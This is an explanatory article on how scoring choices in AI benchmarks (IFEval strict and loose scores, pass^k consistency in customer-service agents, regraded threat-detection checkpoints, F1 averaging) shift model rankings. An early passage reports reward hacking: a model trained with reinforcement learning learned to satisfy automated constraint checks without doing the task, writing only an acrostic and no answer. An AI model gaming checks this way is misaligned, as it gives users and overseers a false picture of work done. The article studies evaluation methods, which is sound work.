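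The engineers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model to follow instructions. They started from 54 handwritten types of constraint, used a language model to expand them to 43,000 constraints, and attached these to ordinary tasks. The model received a reward when its answer passed the checking programs.

It soon learned to pass the checks without doing the task. One prompt asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans does, and required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE". The model wrote the seven letters, one per line, and no answer. The engineers then added a penalty for answers that passed the checks but were poor. A second model scored each answer, which had to beat the average score of eight answers from Qwen3-235B to the same prompt. Finally, the engineers merged this copy with two others, which they had trained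 for general quality and for using tools.

Tsymboi and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to this reward, which directly covered only constraints that code can check. That is plausible, but the test design probably also widened the difference, because the strict test resembles the training more closely than the judged one does. The training constraints and the strict test both came from versions of the same method, in which a language model writes the checking programs.

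The gain was much smaller on public tests. On the English benchmark IFEval, the tuned model scored 0.787 and the base model 0.777. On a Russian version, they scored 0.799 and 0.770. Familiarity with T-Tech's own data doesn't explain the difference, since a version trained without that data scored 0.83 on the in-house strict average, close to the deployed model's 0.85. The kind of constraint is a likelier reason, because T-Tech's test is full of detailed JSON requirements, while only one of IFEval's 25 instruction types involves JSON.

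### The older meaning of strict and loose

T-Tech's names for its scores come from IFEval, where they mean something else. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase. Its strict and loose scores are both based on the same answer and the same instructions. The strict score uses the answer as the model wrote it. The loose score is also based on versions with the markdown emphasis marks, the first line or the last line removed, separately or in combination. This gives eight versions, including the original, and an instruction passes if any of them satisfies it.

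Suppose a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". The model writes a good email but puts the last sentence in bold, so the text ends with "P.S. \*\*I do like the cake\*\*". A person reading the email would see the right words, but the strict check fails it because the asterisks interrupt the exact phrase. The loose check removes the asterisks first, so the email passes.

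The loose check can also pass answers that break the instruction. If the limit is 100 words and an answer has 104, six of them in its opening line, the check drops that line and passes the remaining 98 words. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommended the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

IFEval's loose score accepts an answer if any of eight versions of it passes, and one of those versions is always the original, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict score. T-Tech's Loose-IF score is 23 points below its strict score on whole prompts. The two scores cover different instructions, so the gap doesn't measure slips of format. Loose-IF also isn't loose in the usual sense of lenient, because a judge may grade tone quite severely.

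In 2023, the difference between IFEval's strict and loose scores was small. GPT-4 scored 76.9% of prompts on the strict measure and 79.3% on the loose one, and Google's PaLM 2 S scored 43.1% and 47.0%. IFEval also calculates both scores per instruction, which makes four in all, and papers differ in how they report them. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the strict score per prompt, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four. The same GPT-4 answers would score 76.9% by the first method and 81.3% by the second, so a table that mixed the two could show a lead of more than four points between identical models. Some developers also change the scoring rules. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, gives zero to any answer in the wrong language, regardless of which other instructions it follows.

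### How far the ranking moves

In *CAPITU*, Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026) applied both IFEval rules to 18 models on 200 prompts about Brazilian literature. Most of these researchers work at Maritaca AI, which makes the Sabiá models, a proprietary family specialised in Portuguese. Five of the 18 models are from that family, and two of them, Sabiazinho-4 and Sabiazinho-3, appear in the table below with some of their rivals.

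| | Strict | Loose | Strict rank | Loose rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 98.5% | 98.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 87.0% | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 93.0% | 8 | joint 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.5% | 85.0% | 12 | 9 |
| Sabiazinho-3 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 14 | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning | 79.5% | 84.5% | 15 | joint 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.5% | 84.0% | 18 | joint 12 |

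The same four models lead under both rules, but six of the 18 move by three places or more. Haiku rises the furthest, from last place to joint twelfth. Seven models, including Sabiazinho-4, get the same score under both rules.

The paper's abstract compares Sabiazinho-4's 87.0% with Haiku's 73.5% and notes that Sabiazinho-4 cost far less to run. Under loose scoring, its lead over Haiku shrinks from 13.5 points to 3, or six prompts out of 200, which could easily be luck, and its one-point lead over Sonnet becomes a six-point deficit. It is still much cheaper than Haiku, at $0.13 for the whole benchmark compared with $1.12.

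Haiku lost most of these points by putting a heading above its answer. One prompt required the answer to begin with the word "Observando". Haiku's heading began with that word, but a markdown heading starts with "#", so the answer failed. Haiku made this mistake on 13 prompts, and its headings also spoiled five acrostics. That total of 18 is close to the 21 prompts Haiku regained under loose scoring, though some of the 18 would have failed anyway. The "Observando" answer, for example, had 160 words when the prompt required at least 180.

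Loose scoring checks each instruction separately, so an answer can pass two instructions even if no single version of it meets both. One of the spoiled acrostics had to spell "CÉU" and have exactly eight lines. Haiku wrote a heading and seven lines of text. The answer has eight lines only if the heading is counted, and starts with C only if the heading is removed, so it could pass both instructions under the loose rule.

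The checking programs also make mistakes. A human reviewer examined 100 of their verdicts and overturned 8 of the 47 failures, but none of the 53 passes. Five of the eight errors came from a check that required bullet lists to have a minimum number of items, which the prompt never mentioned. Bonás and colleagues estimate that fixing such errors would raise most strict scores by one or two points.

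### Separating format from ability

Scoring a model under both rules, before and after fine-tuning, helps show what the training taught it. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) sets out the calculation. The points lost to format errors before training, minus those lost afterwards, are the part of the gain that came from format. The rest of the gain came from better answers.

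*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) shows how large the format part can be. It fine-tuned small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about the law of Bangladesh and scored them in three ways. The exact parser accepted only an answer on a line in the required form. The lenient parser also accepted answers written in other ways. The third method ignored the written answer and used whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability.

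| Qwen3.5-2B | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parser | 4.0% | 54.0% | 50.0 points |
| Lenient parser | 33.2% | 54.0% | about 21 points |
| Most probable letter | 51.0% | 54.0% | 3.0 points |

Before tuning, the model followed the required format in 5.8% of its answers. Almost the whole 50-point gain came from learning to state a choice that it could already make. Tuning raised the score of another small model, Gemma-4-E2B, by 10.1 points under the exact parser but lowered it by 2.5 under the third method. For Qwen3.5-4B, which already followed the format 98.7% of the time, the gain hardly depended on the scoring method. Scoring also matters on arithmetic problems. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) describes an untuned model that scored 21.0% under strict scoring but 63.5% under lenient scoring, level with its tuned versions.

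A fine-tuned model's lead over frontier models can remain after correcting for format. *Guides That Cause Actions* (2026) tested fine-tuned models and three proprietary ones on choosing the next action on a web page. The best fine-tuned model scored about 43%, compared with 26.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 25.9% for GPT-5.5 and 20.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The parser could read nearly all of the output from Claude and GPT-5.5, so format explains almost none of their deficit. It could read Gemini's output on only 70.5% of steps. On those steps, Gemini was right about 29% of the time, slightly more often than the other two were on theirs. Format therefore changed the order of the frontier models, but the best fine-tuned model still led all three. The paper presents the fine-tuned models' lead as the expected effect of training for the task, and does not claim that they are more capable in general.

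Training can also improve a model's answers without making them easier for software to read. In *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026) studied methods that make small random changes to a model's weights and keep the changes that raise its score. One method has 50 altered copies vote on each answer, while another combines the useful changes into a single model. They tested both on five models with up to eight billion parameters and measured how much each method's gain shrank when a strict parser replaced a relaxed one. On average, the vote's gain shrank the most. The combined model kept about as much of its gain as a single altered copy did.

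Relaxed scoring would therefore have overstated the vote's performance. Under strict scoring, the vote still had the highest average, at 56.3%, compared with 50.0% for the combined model and 41.9% for the untuned models. Zhang and colleagues also examined the answers that the combined model corrected. Some of the original answers in school mathematics had been right but in the wrong format, while many in two harder sets of problems had been wrong in substance.

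### What a lead in format is worth

If a tuned model's lead disappears under loose scoring, the tuning probably improved mostly its answer format. This conclusion holds only if the loose scoring is accurate. For example, a parser that takes the last number in an answer may give credit for an intermediate step, which can hide a real difference between two models.

An advantage in formatting is still useful when a program has to read the output. Formatting was the main fault in a fifth of the responses T-Tech examined.

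A frontier model may be able to close a gap in format easily, however. Many providers offer a setting that forces the model's output to be valid JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compares this setting with a written request for JSON on hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o, a proprietary model from 2024, solved 56% of the problems when it could answer freely, 51% with the setting on and 40% when long instructions described the JSON it should write. A tester who used the long instructions instead of the setting would have scored the model 11 points lower.

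GPT-4o-mini also did better when it reasoned first and formatted its answer afterwards. It solved 56.7% of such problems that way, compared with 37.4% when it had to do both at once and 59.6% with no format requirement. Newer models may lose less accuracy, but a fair comparison should still let the frontier model produce the required format in the best available way.

A single line of instruction may also be enough, though CAPITU gives some reason for doubt. Its prompts specified which word to begin with, but Haiku still put a heading first. An instruction to write plain text without headings would address the problem more directly, but Bonás and colleagues did not test one. Enforced JSON guarantees that a program can read the output, but not that the values are right.

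T-Tech cannot send its data to a frontier model, so its realistic alternatives are other models it can run itself. The most useful missing comparison is the base model with software enforcing its JSON output. If that setup came close to 0.81 on whole prompts, T-Tech could have had most of the strict gain without training. The rest would come from following instructions that the software cannot enforce, such as a word limit on replies.

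## Customer-service agents: succeeding once and succeeding every time

In April 2025, the software company Salesforce described xLAM-2, a family of open-weight models it had fine-tuned to use tools. Its researchers reported that the models beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at simulated customer service and were more consistent when they repeated a task. The models did beat some of those rivals by a few points, but there is little evidence that they were more consistent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models tested, so neither result applies to today's frontier models.

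### The test and the training data

*τ-bench* (2024) tests an agent that handles customer requests for a shop or an airline, with another language model playing the customer. The agent has to follow a written policy, ask for missing details and use tools that look up or change records. It succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the customer has received the required information, so an agent that refunds the wrong purchase fails even if the rest of the conversation went well.

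*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Salesforce made the training data. A language model received a sample of τ-bench's tools, policy rules and records, and wrote a new task with the customer's aim and the correct actions. Programs ran the actions and checked them against the policy, and a committee of language models voted on whether the actions fitted the request. Rejected tasks went back for revision with comments, which raised the success rate of this step from 28% to 70%. GPT-4o then played the agent in up to three conversations per task, and Salesforce kept only the conversations that reached the right result.

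xLAM-2 therefore learned from one of the models it was later compared with, but only from that model's successes. The training tasks were new, but their tools, policies and databases were those of the test.

### Results on a single run

The scores below are averages over at least five runs. Salesforce took the Claude figures from Anthropic's announcements.

| | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
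| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 50.4% | 26.0% | 38.2% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 67.1% | 45.2% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 43.0% | 52.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 62.6% | 36.0% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | 71.5% | 48.8% | 60.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.3% | 41.2% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, optimised prompt | 81.2% | 58.4% | 69.8% |

The largest xLAM-2 model beat GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet but trailed the updated 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 18 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, probably its base model, so the training worked on this test. But a better prompt alone raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 10 points, three times xLAM-2's lead over GPT-4o.

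The result was also affected by the simulated customer, which sometimes drifted from its instructions. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore tried a steadier one, which drafted four replies at each turn and sent the best. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 62.8% to 67.0% and xLAM-2's from 67.1% to 68.8%, cutting xLAM-2's lead from 4.3 points to 1.8. Some of the original lead may have come from xLAM-2 coping better when the customer drifted. Run-to-run variation could also explain the change, since the 2.5-point drop has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

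### How to measure repeated success

pass@k, which needs only one success in k runs, suits work in which a cheap check can pick out the good attempt, such as code with tests. pass^k, which needs all k runs to succeed, suits work that has to go right every time. With k = 1 the two are the same.

To estimate them, a tester runs the task n times, with n at least k, and counts the successes, c. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for that task are:

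- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For each task, pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded, and pass@k is one minus the share in which every run failed. The tester then averages each measure over tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. There are five ways to choose four of those runs, and only one leaves out the failure, so pass^4 is 1/5, or 20%. pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the runs include a success. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 41%, but this shortcut overestimates on average. For example, if an agent solves a task half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. With two test runs, squaring the observed rate gives 37.5% on average, while the counting method gives 25%.

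Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts at each task that must all succeed. Suppose model A always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has an 85% chance of solving any task on each attempt. At k = 1, B leads by 85% to 80%. At k = 2, A still scores 80%, but B drops to about 72% if its attempts are independent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
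| One run | 80% | 85% |
| pass^2 | 80% | 72% |
| pass^4 | 80% | 52% |
| pass@4 | 80% | 99.9% |

B leads on one run, but A leads when two or more runs must all succeed. Which agent is better depends on the business. If a hundred customers each call once with a different request, B satisfies 85 of them and A satisfies 80. But A's failures are predictable, so a company can find out which requests A cannot handle and send those to a person, whereas B could fail on any request. pass^k also matters when the same request recurs, as common requests do in customer service.

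### Fine-tuned agents over repeated runs

Prabhakar and colleagues plotted pass^k for k from 1 to 5, and the xLAM-2 scores fell less than their rivals' as k grew. On airline tasks, the 70-billion-parameter model started slightly behind Claude (presumably the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) but was ahead by k = 5, the same kind of reversal as between models A and B. Salesforce advertises "exceptional consistency across trials" on *Llama xLAM 2 8b fc r*, the download page for a smaller model in the family.

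That phrase may overstate a result on 50 airline tasks. If the researchers ran each task five times, pass^5 is the share of tasks that succeeded all five times. A score of 20 to 40% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so a small lead at k = 5 could easily be luck. The slower decline on both retail and airline tasks is better evidence, though it comes from the models' developer.

A 2026 study compares a fine-tuned open model with more recent rivals and gives exact figures. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B on τ-bench's airline tasks and tested it on 50 tasks from an updated version, τ²-bench. One training method rewarded only the final outcome, and the other also rewarded individual steps, based on how strongly each kind of step correlated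 with success.

| | One run | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 58.0% | not reported |
| Reward for the outcome only | 68.0% | 44.0% |
| Reward for steps as well | 69.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | not reported |

The two trained versions are 1.5 points apart when scored on one run and 9 points apart when they must succeed in all four. With 50 tasks, even 9 points could be chance. If all tasks were equally hard, a model with a 68% success rate would succeed in all four runs on about 21% of them (0.68^4). Both trained versions score far above that, so they must solve many tasks nearly every time and fail most of their runs on others.

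The lack of pass^4 scores for the starting model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matters more, because without them readers can't tell whether training made the model more consistent or whether it is more reliable than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the paper's other comparison, a trained four-billion-parameter model scores 66.7% against GPT-4.1's 49.4%, but it scored 63.8% before training, so training accounts for little of its lead. That comparison also seems to mix benchmarks. The 22.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku is identical to its score on the older τ-bench airline tasks in Salesforce's table, though the trained models ran on τ²-bench. Scores from different releases often aren't comparable. According to *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026), τ-bench 2.0.0, released in October 2026, can't be compared with earlier versions.

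Modecrua and colleagues had the agent choose its most probable output at every step, so most of the variation between repeated runs probably came from the simulated customer. Their pass^4 therefore mainly measures whether the agent can handle the same request when it is worded differently, and reflects less of the agent's own randomness.

### Steadier, or able to do more

Fine-tuning could raise a model's score without enabling it to solve any new tasks. A model that solves a task in three runs out of ten can already produce the right sequence of steps. If training makes that sequence more probable and raises the success rate to nine in ten, the one-run score and pass^k both go up. Pass@k for a large k hardly changes, because the untuned model would also have solved the task given enough attempts.

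An agent could improve greatly without solving any new tasks if it succeeded every time on the tasks it now solves only sometimes. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran three models 50 times each on 200 tasks from τ²-bench. GPT-5-mini had both successes and failures on 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking on 111 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94.

A developer could tell the two kinds of gain apart by running the model many times on each task, before and after tuning, and publishing both pass@k and pass^k. If the two versions converge on pass@k as k grows but the tuned one stays ahead on pass^k, tuning has made the model more consistent. If the tuned model regularly solves tasks that the original never solved, tuning has extended the range of tasks it can solve. Many runs are needed because a model that solves a task 5% of the time will solve it at least once in only 19% of tests with four runs, compared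 with 92% of tests with 50. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports both measures for its trained agents, but only up to k = 4.

Published scores sometimes allow a rough version of this test. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-4B on τ-bench's retail training tasks in two ways. One, rejection fine-tuning, used records of successful runs. The other, their own method, CAST, used successful runs in which a second model had judged each action before the agent took it. The published percentages are consistent with four runs on each of 115 test tasks, so readers can work out how many tasks each version solved.

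| | One run | pass^4 | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before tuning | 7.2% | 6.1% | 7 | 9 or 10 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 27.6% | 12.2% | 14 | 45 to 65 |
| CAST | 26.1% | 16.5% | 19 | 39 to 55 |

Both kinds of tuning made the model more consistent and also greatly increased the number of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts, from at most ten to at least 39. The original may solve some of the added tasks once in fifty attempts, and its very low score on retail tasks, compared with 32.5% on airline tasks, suggests a basic difficulty with retail. Rejection fine-tuning scored higher than CAST on one run, but CAST scored higher on four. The ranges in the last column would fit a trade-off between solving more tasks and solving them consistently, but they overlap, and a difference of five tasks in 115 could be luck.

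*SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency differently, dividing the all-runs score by the one-run score, so that 1 means perfect consistency. On four runs, the untuned Qwen3-4B in this table gets 0.85 and the CAST version 0.63. The untuned model gets the higher ratio because it fails almost every task on every run, so the ratio is only useful alongside the scores it comes from.

### Repeats and close variants at the frontier

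Current frontier models still lose points when they have to succeed every time, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people can answer without special knowledge, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants that change names, order or visual details. Every model answered every prompt six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four runs each, which takes 16 correct answers.

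| | One run | Same prompt, four runs | Whole family, 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single run and averaged 86% on whole families. Kelly and colleagues tested 29 models, including 11 older ones. All came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and none were open-weight, so the results do not yet show whether open models, fine-tuned or not, are less consistent than proprietary ones with similar single-run scores.

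Repeating the same prompt lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's score by less than 2 points, and adding the variants lowered it by another 13. Its family score is close to the 77% expected if success on one variant were independent of success on the others. Most failing families had failures on only one of their four prompts. A model can therefore answer a question correctly every time and still fail another that a person would consider the same, and a test that only repeats its prompts won't detect this.

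These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt.

Kelly and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning effort, and concluded that extra reasoning mostly improves reliability and adds little to what a model can solve. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5's family pass^4 rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, while its chance of at least one success in a family was over 99% at both settings. But the second measure requires only one success in 16 attempts across four different prompts, so it had almost no room to rise. On single prompts, more reasoning also increased what Sonnet could solve. Its pass@4 rose from 86.4% to 94.5%, while its pass^4 rose about twice as much, from 71.4% to 89.2%.

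### Tasks outside the training

A high pass^k on tasks that share their tools and policies with the training data says little about an agent's reliability anywhere else.

*RODS* (2026) treats xLAM-2's retail and airline scores as invalid evidence of generalisation for this reason, and adds τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which xLAM-2's training did not cover. The eight-billion-parameter xLAM-2 scored 57.5% on retail and 12.5% on telecom, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probably its base model, scored 5.9% and 22.5%. A gain of more than 50 points on retail brought no visible gain on telecom. The telecom percentages suggest a set of about 40 tasks, so xLAM-2 would have completed four fewer than Llama, a difference too small to prove that training did harm. After its retail training, the CAST version of Qwen3-4B fell from 24% to 12% on pass^4 for airline tasks but rose from 10% to 30% on a set of 20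 telehealth tasks.

Results on other tests are mixed. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), xLAM-2-70B completed 48.7% of single tasks and 7.8% of whole sessions, while GPT-4o completed 54.9% and 11.7%, the reverse of their order on τ-bench. The untuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct completed only 14.1% of tasks and no sessions, so some of xLAM's skill with tools seems to carry over. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) found broader transfer. Training on one simulated customer-support department raised a model's score by 7.4 points on τ²-bench retail, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on a benchmark of very different work, such as managing servers and grading coursework.

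The tools an agent uses can change after deployment. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested fine-tuned open models with working tools, then with server errors and altered tool formats. With working tools, LoopTool-8B scored 71% and MUA-RL-8B 68%, a gap well within chance. When the tool formats changed, LoopTool-8B fell to 37% and MUA-RL-8B to 48%. Repeating the test with the original tools would not have revealed that difference, but a company would encounter it as soon as an update to its booking system changed the tool formats.

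## Threat detection and evidence extraction: regrading the same kind of work

Changing the scoring rule can change how models rank, even on the same runs. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Averlon tested 26 models, none of them fine-tuned for the task, on writing rules that detect cyberattacks. The typical open-weight model scored higher than the typical proprietary one at two stages of the work under the benchmark's own scoring, but lower at both when the researchers regraded the same runs.

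### What each stage rewards

Microsoft's security researchers built the benchmark by carrying out attacks on test systems and keeping the logs, as Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues describe in *CTI-REALM* (2026). In one of its 50 tasks, the agent has to detect attackers who use the Linux command "at" to schedule commands for later. It earns points at five checkpoints:

- C0: finding a relevant report on the attack.
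- C1: identifying the attackers' techniques in a public catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK.
- C2: finding the log tables that hold traces of the attack.
- C3: running queries on the logs.
- C4: submitting a detection, which consists of a query and a Sigma rule (a rule in an open format that different security systems can use).

The final detection accounts for 65% of the total score. Chakraborty and colleagues also meant the checkpoints to serve as training rewards, which may explain why the earlier ones mostly reward activity. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) wanted to score what the agent submits, so they wrote new measures for every checkpoint except C0, which has no reference in the answer key.

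On C1, the benchmark searched everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning, for the technique identifiers in the answer key. An agent that mentioned ten techniques got full marks if the right one was among them, but a more specific version of the right technique earned nothing. The new measure uses only the techniques the agent attached to its Sigma rule, and three judge models check which of them match the key. The score is now F1, so wrong guesses lower it. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the listed techniques that are right and recall R is the share of the right techniques that are listed.

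On C2, an agent got credit for each relevant table it looked up with two exploration tools, so looking up all 12 tables earned a perfect score. A table it queried without first looking it up earned nothing. The new score is the F1 of the tables the submitted query reads. Garg and colleagues also had to correct the answer key. Its reference queries found nothing in 16 of the listed tables, but the judges found the attack in nine of those 16.

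C3 originally required an agent to run two different queries that returned data. Chakraborty and colleagues meant this to reward agents for refining their queries, but an agent whose first query worked had little reason to write another. The new check is whether the agent had tested the query it submitted. GPT-5.6-terra passed the old check on 52% of tasks and the new one on all of them. Nemotron-3-Ultra fell from 78% to 48% because it often submitted a query that it had not run successfully.

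For C4, the benchmark checked the rows of data that the agent had pasted into its answer, without running the submitted query. One matching row earned a full score, even if the query missed every other trace of the attack. Garg and colleagues ran each query and compared the events it returned with those from the reference queries. They could do this on only 36 tasks, because in the other 14 at least one reference query returned nothing. For the Sigma rule, the benchmark's judge had applied a general checklist, while the new judges compared the rule with the answer key.

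### How the comparison changed

These are the median scores of the 19 open-weight and 7 proprietary models:

| | Old score, open-weight | Old score, proprietary | New score, open-weight | New score, proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, techniques | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| C2, log tables | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| C3, running queries | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| C4, query | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
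| C4, Sigma rule | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In the C1 reversal, both scores are meant to measure the same ability, and the old one measured it badly. In the C3 reversal, the scores measure different habits, so the old one may still accurately record how often agents ran several queries.

Much of the change comes from three of the seven proprietary models, all versions of GPT-5.6, which gained between 0.23 and 0.36 on C1. These three and Grok 4.6, which had the next largest gain, return their reasoning in encrypted form, so the old method had less text to search for an identifier. Hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 5 doesn't show its reasoning either and scored 0.71 under the old method. On C3, the GPT-5.6 models ran few queries but nearly always tested the one they submitted. Without the GPT-5.6 models, the proprietary group would have led on C3 under both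 scores, with medians of 0.97 and 0.93.

Favouritism by the judges probably doesn't explain the proprietary models' gains, because all three judges are open-weight models.

The medians also depend on which models are in each group, and the open-weight group includes several small ones. A buyer is more likely to care about the best models. In the new scores, the best open-weight model and the best proprietary one are within 0.04 of each other on each measure. Garg and colleagues warn against ranking models by such gaps, since each model attempted each task once.

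Further down, some ranks changed a lot. On the C4 query, GPT-5.6-luna rose from joint 21st to joint second, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 fell from joint fourth to joint 15th. The smaller set of tasks may explain some of this, but a model that wrote good queries and pasted their results badly would also rise this way.

The overall score is no more stable. GLM-5.3-flash, an open-weight model, came first with 0.74, ahead of Grok 4.6 at 0.71 and GPT-5.6-sol at 0.68, but another run of GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70. Half of the overall score comes from the pasted rows. If the new query score replaced that half, GLM-5.3-flash and GPT-5.6-sol would both get about 0.78, a rough figure because the two query scores cover different numbers of tasks. Garg and colleagues chose not to calculate a new overall score because many weightings would be defensible. The difference in cost is much clearer, with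 GLM-5.3-flash's run costing $2 and Claude Opus 5's costing $50.

All of these scores come from runs with a generous message limit. Under the published limit of 70 messages, an agent that used them all before submitting scored zero at every checkpoint, including those it had already passed. DeepSeek-v4-flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks. Its overall score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when it had enough messages to finish.

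### Near misses and wrong answers

Scoring the same output at several levels of strictness can show what kind of errors a model makes. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, had GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models extract facts from 52 scientific papers. A judge compared the results with records that an expert had made by hand, using three rules:

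- Strict matching requires the same meaning, so "USA" matches "United States".
- Medium matching also accepts extra detail, such as "children aged 5–18 years" where the record has "children".
- Lenient matching also accepts missing detail, such as "children" where the record has "children aged 5–18 years".

Even the strict rule allows differences in wording, so it doesn't test format as the corporate assistant's tests do. The table gives averages over the five models. The first three rows are F1 scores, and the last two are the share of answers that were exactly right.

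| | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, sample size or population | 53.4% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| Population together with sample size, country or both | 20.7% | 42.7% | 71.3% |
| Variables together with units, methods or results | 35.8% | 42.5% | 47.2% |
| Final answers about countries and sample sizes | 39.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Final answers about variables and methods | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

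In the second row, the score more than triples, so most of the answers that failed strict matching had the right facts in too much or too little detail. Most of the errors seem to come from the population. Under medium matching, the models averaged about 83% on the country alone and 75% on the sample size, but only 41% on the population. Tan and colleagues attribute the drop between the first two rows to the difficulty of combining several facts. But every task in the second row includes the population, and the average for those tasks, 42.7%, is about the same as for the population alone. Combining the population with other facts may therefore have lowered the scores very little.

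Looser matching helps much less with variables, because most variable errors are more serious, such as missing a variable or linking it to the wrong result.

The scores for final answers don't change at all because the answers are mostly counts and averages, and none of the three rules gives credit for a wrong number. Small errors earlier in the work are enough to make these answers wrong. If a model finds nine of ten countries, its list has an F1 of 0.95, but its count is wrong. The wrong answers may therefore have been close, and a rule that accepted numbers within 5% might have raised the scores.

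Tan and colleagues give individual models' scores only under medium matching, so their results don't show whether the ranking changes under a different matching rule. It easily could, because the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B leads GPT-5.4 by about 5 points on the tasks in the second row, while switching between strict and lenient matching changes the average by 51 points. If GPT-5.4 tends to leave out more detail, lenient matching could put it ahead.

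Other studies have found that changing the scoring rule can reorder models or leave their order unchanged. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, graded twelve models' answers about Indian financial regulation first by text matching and then with a small model as judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth place to first, and only one model kept its rank. The judge agreed with another judge on only 80% of the answers they both graded, so its ranking isn't necessarily better. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *Beyond Exact Match*, had two models extract details such as brand and colour from product descriptions. Accepting partial matches raised one model's F1 by 0.121 and the other's by 0.109, and their order stayed the same. A looser rule reverses the order of two models only if the lower one gains more than the higher one, by more than the original gap between them.

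### Micro-F1 and macro-F1

How a test combines its categories can also change which model wins. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to label 1,453 citations as correct or as having one of nine kinds of error. Two of the ten labels cover almost two-thirds of the citations, while the rarest applies to 18.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a category with 18 citations counts as much as one with 500. Micro-F1 is a single F1 score calculated from the pooled decisions for all categories. When every citation gets exactly one label, each mistake is a false alarm for one category and a miss for another. Precision and recall are then equal, and micro-F1 is the share of citations labelled correctly.

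Suppose a test has 95 accurate citations and 5 that reverse the meaning of their source. Model A labels all 100 as accurate. Model B finds four of the five reversals but also labels seven accurate citations as reversed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for accurate citations | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| F1 for reversed citations | 0% | 50.0% |
| Micro-F1 | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 48.7% | 72.8% |

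Model A wins on micro-F1 without finding a single error, and Model B wins easily on macro-F1.

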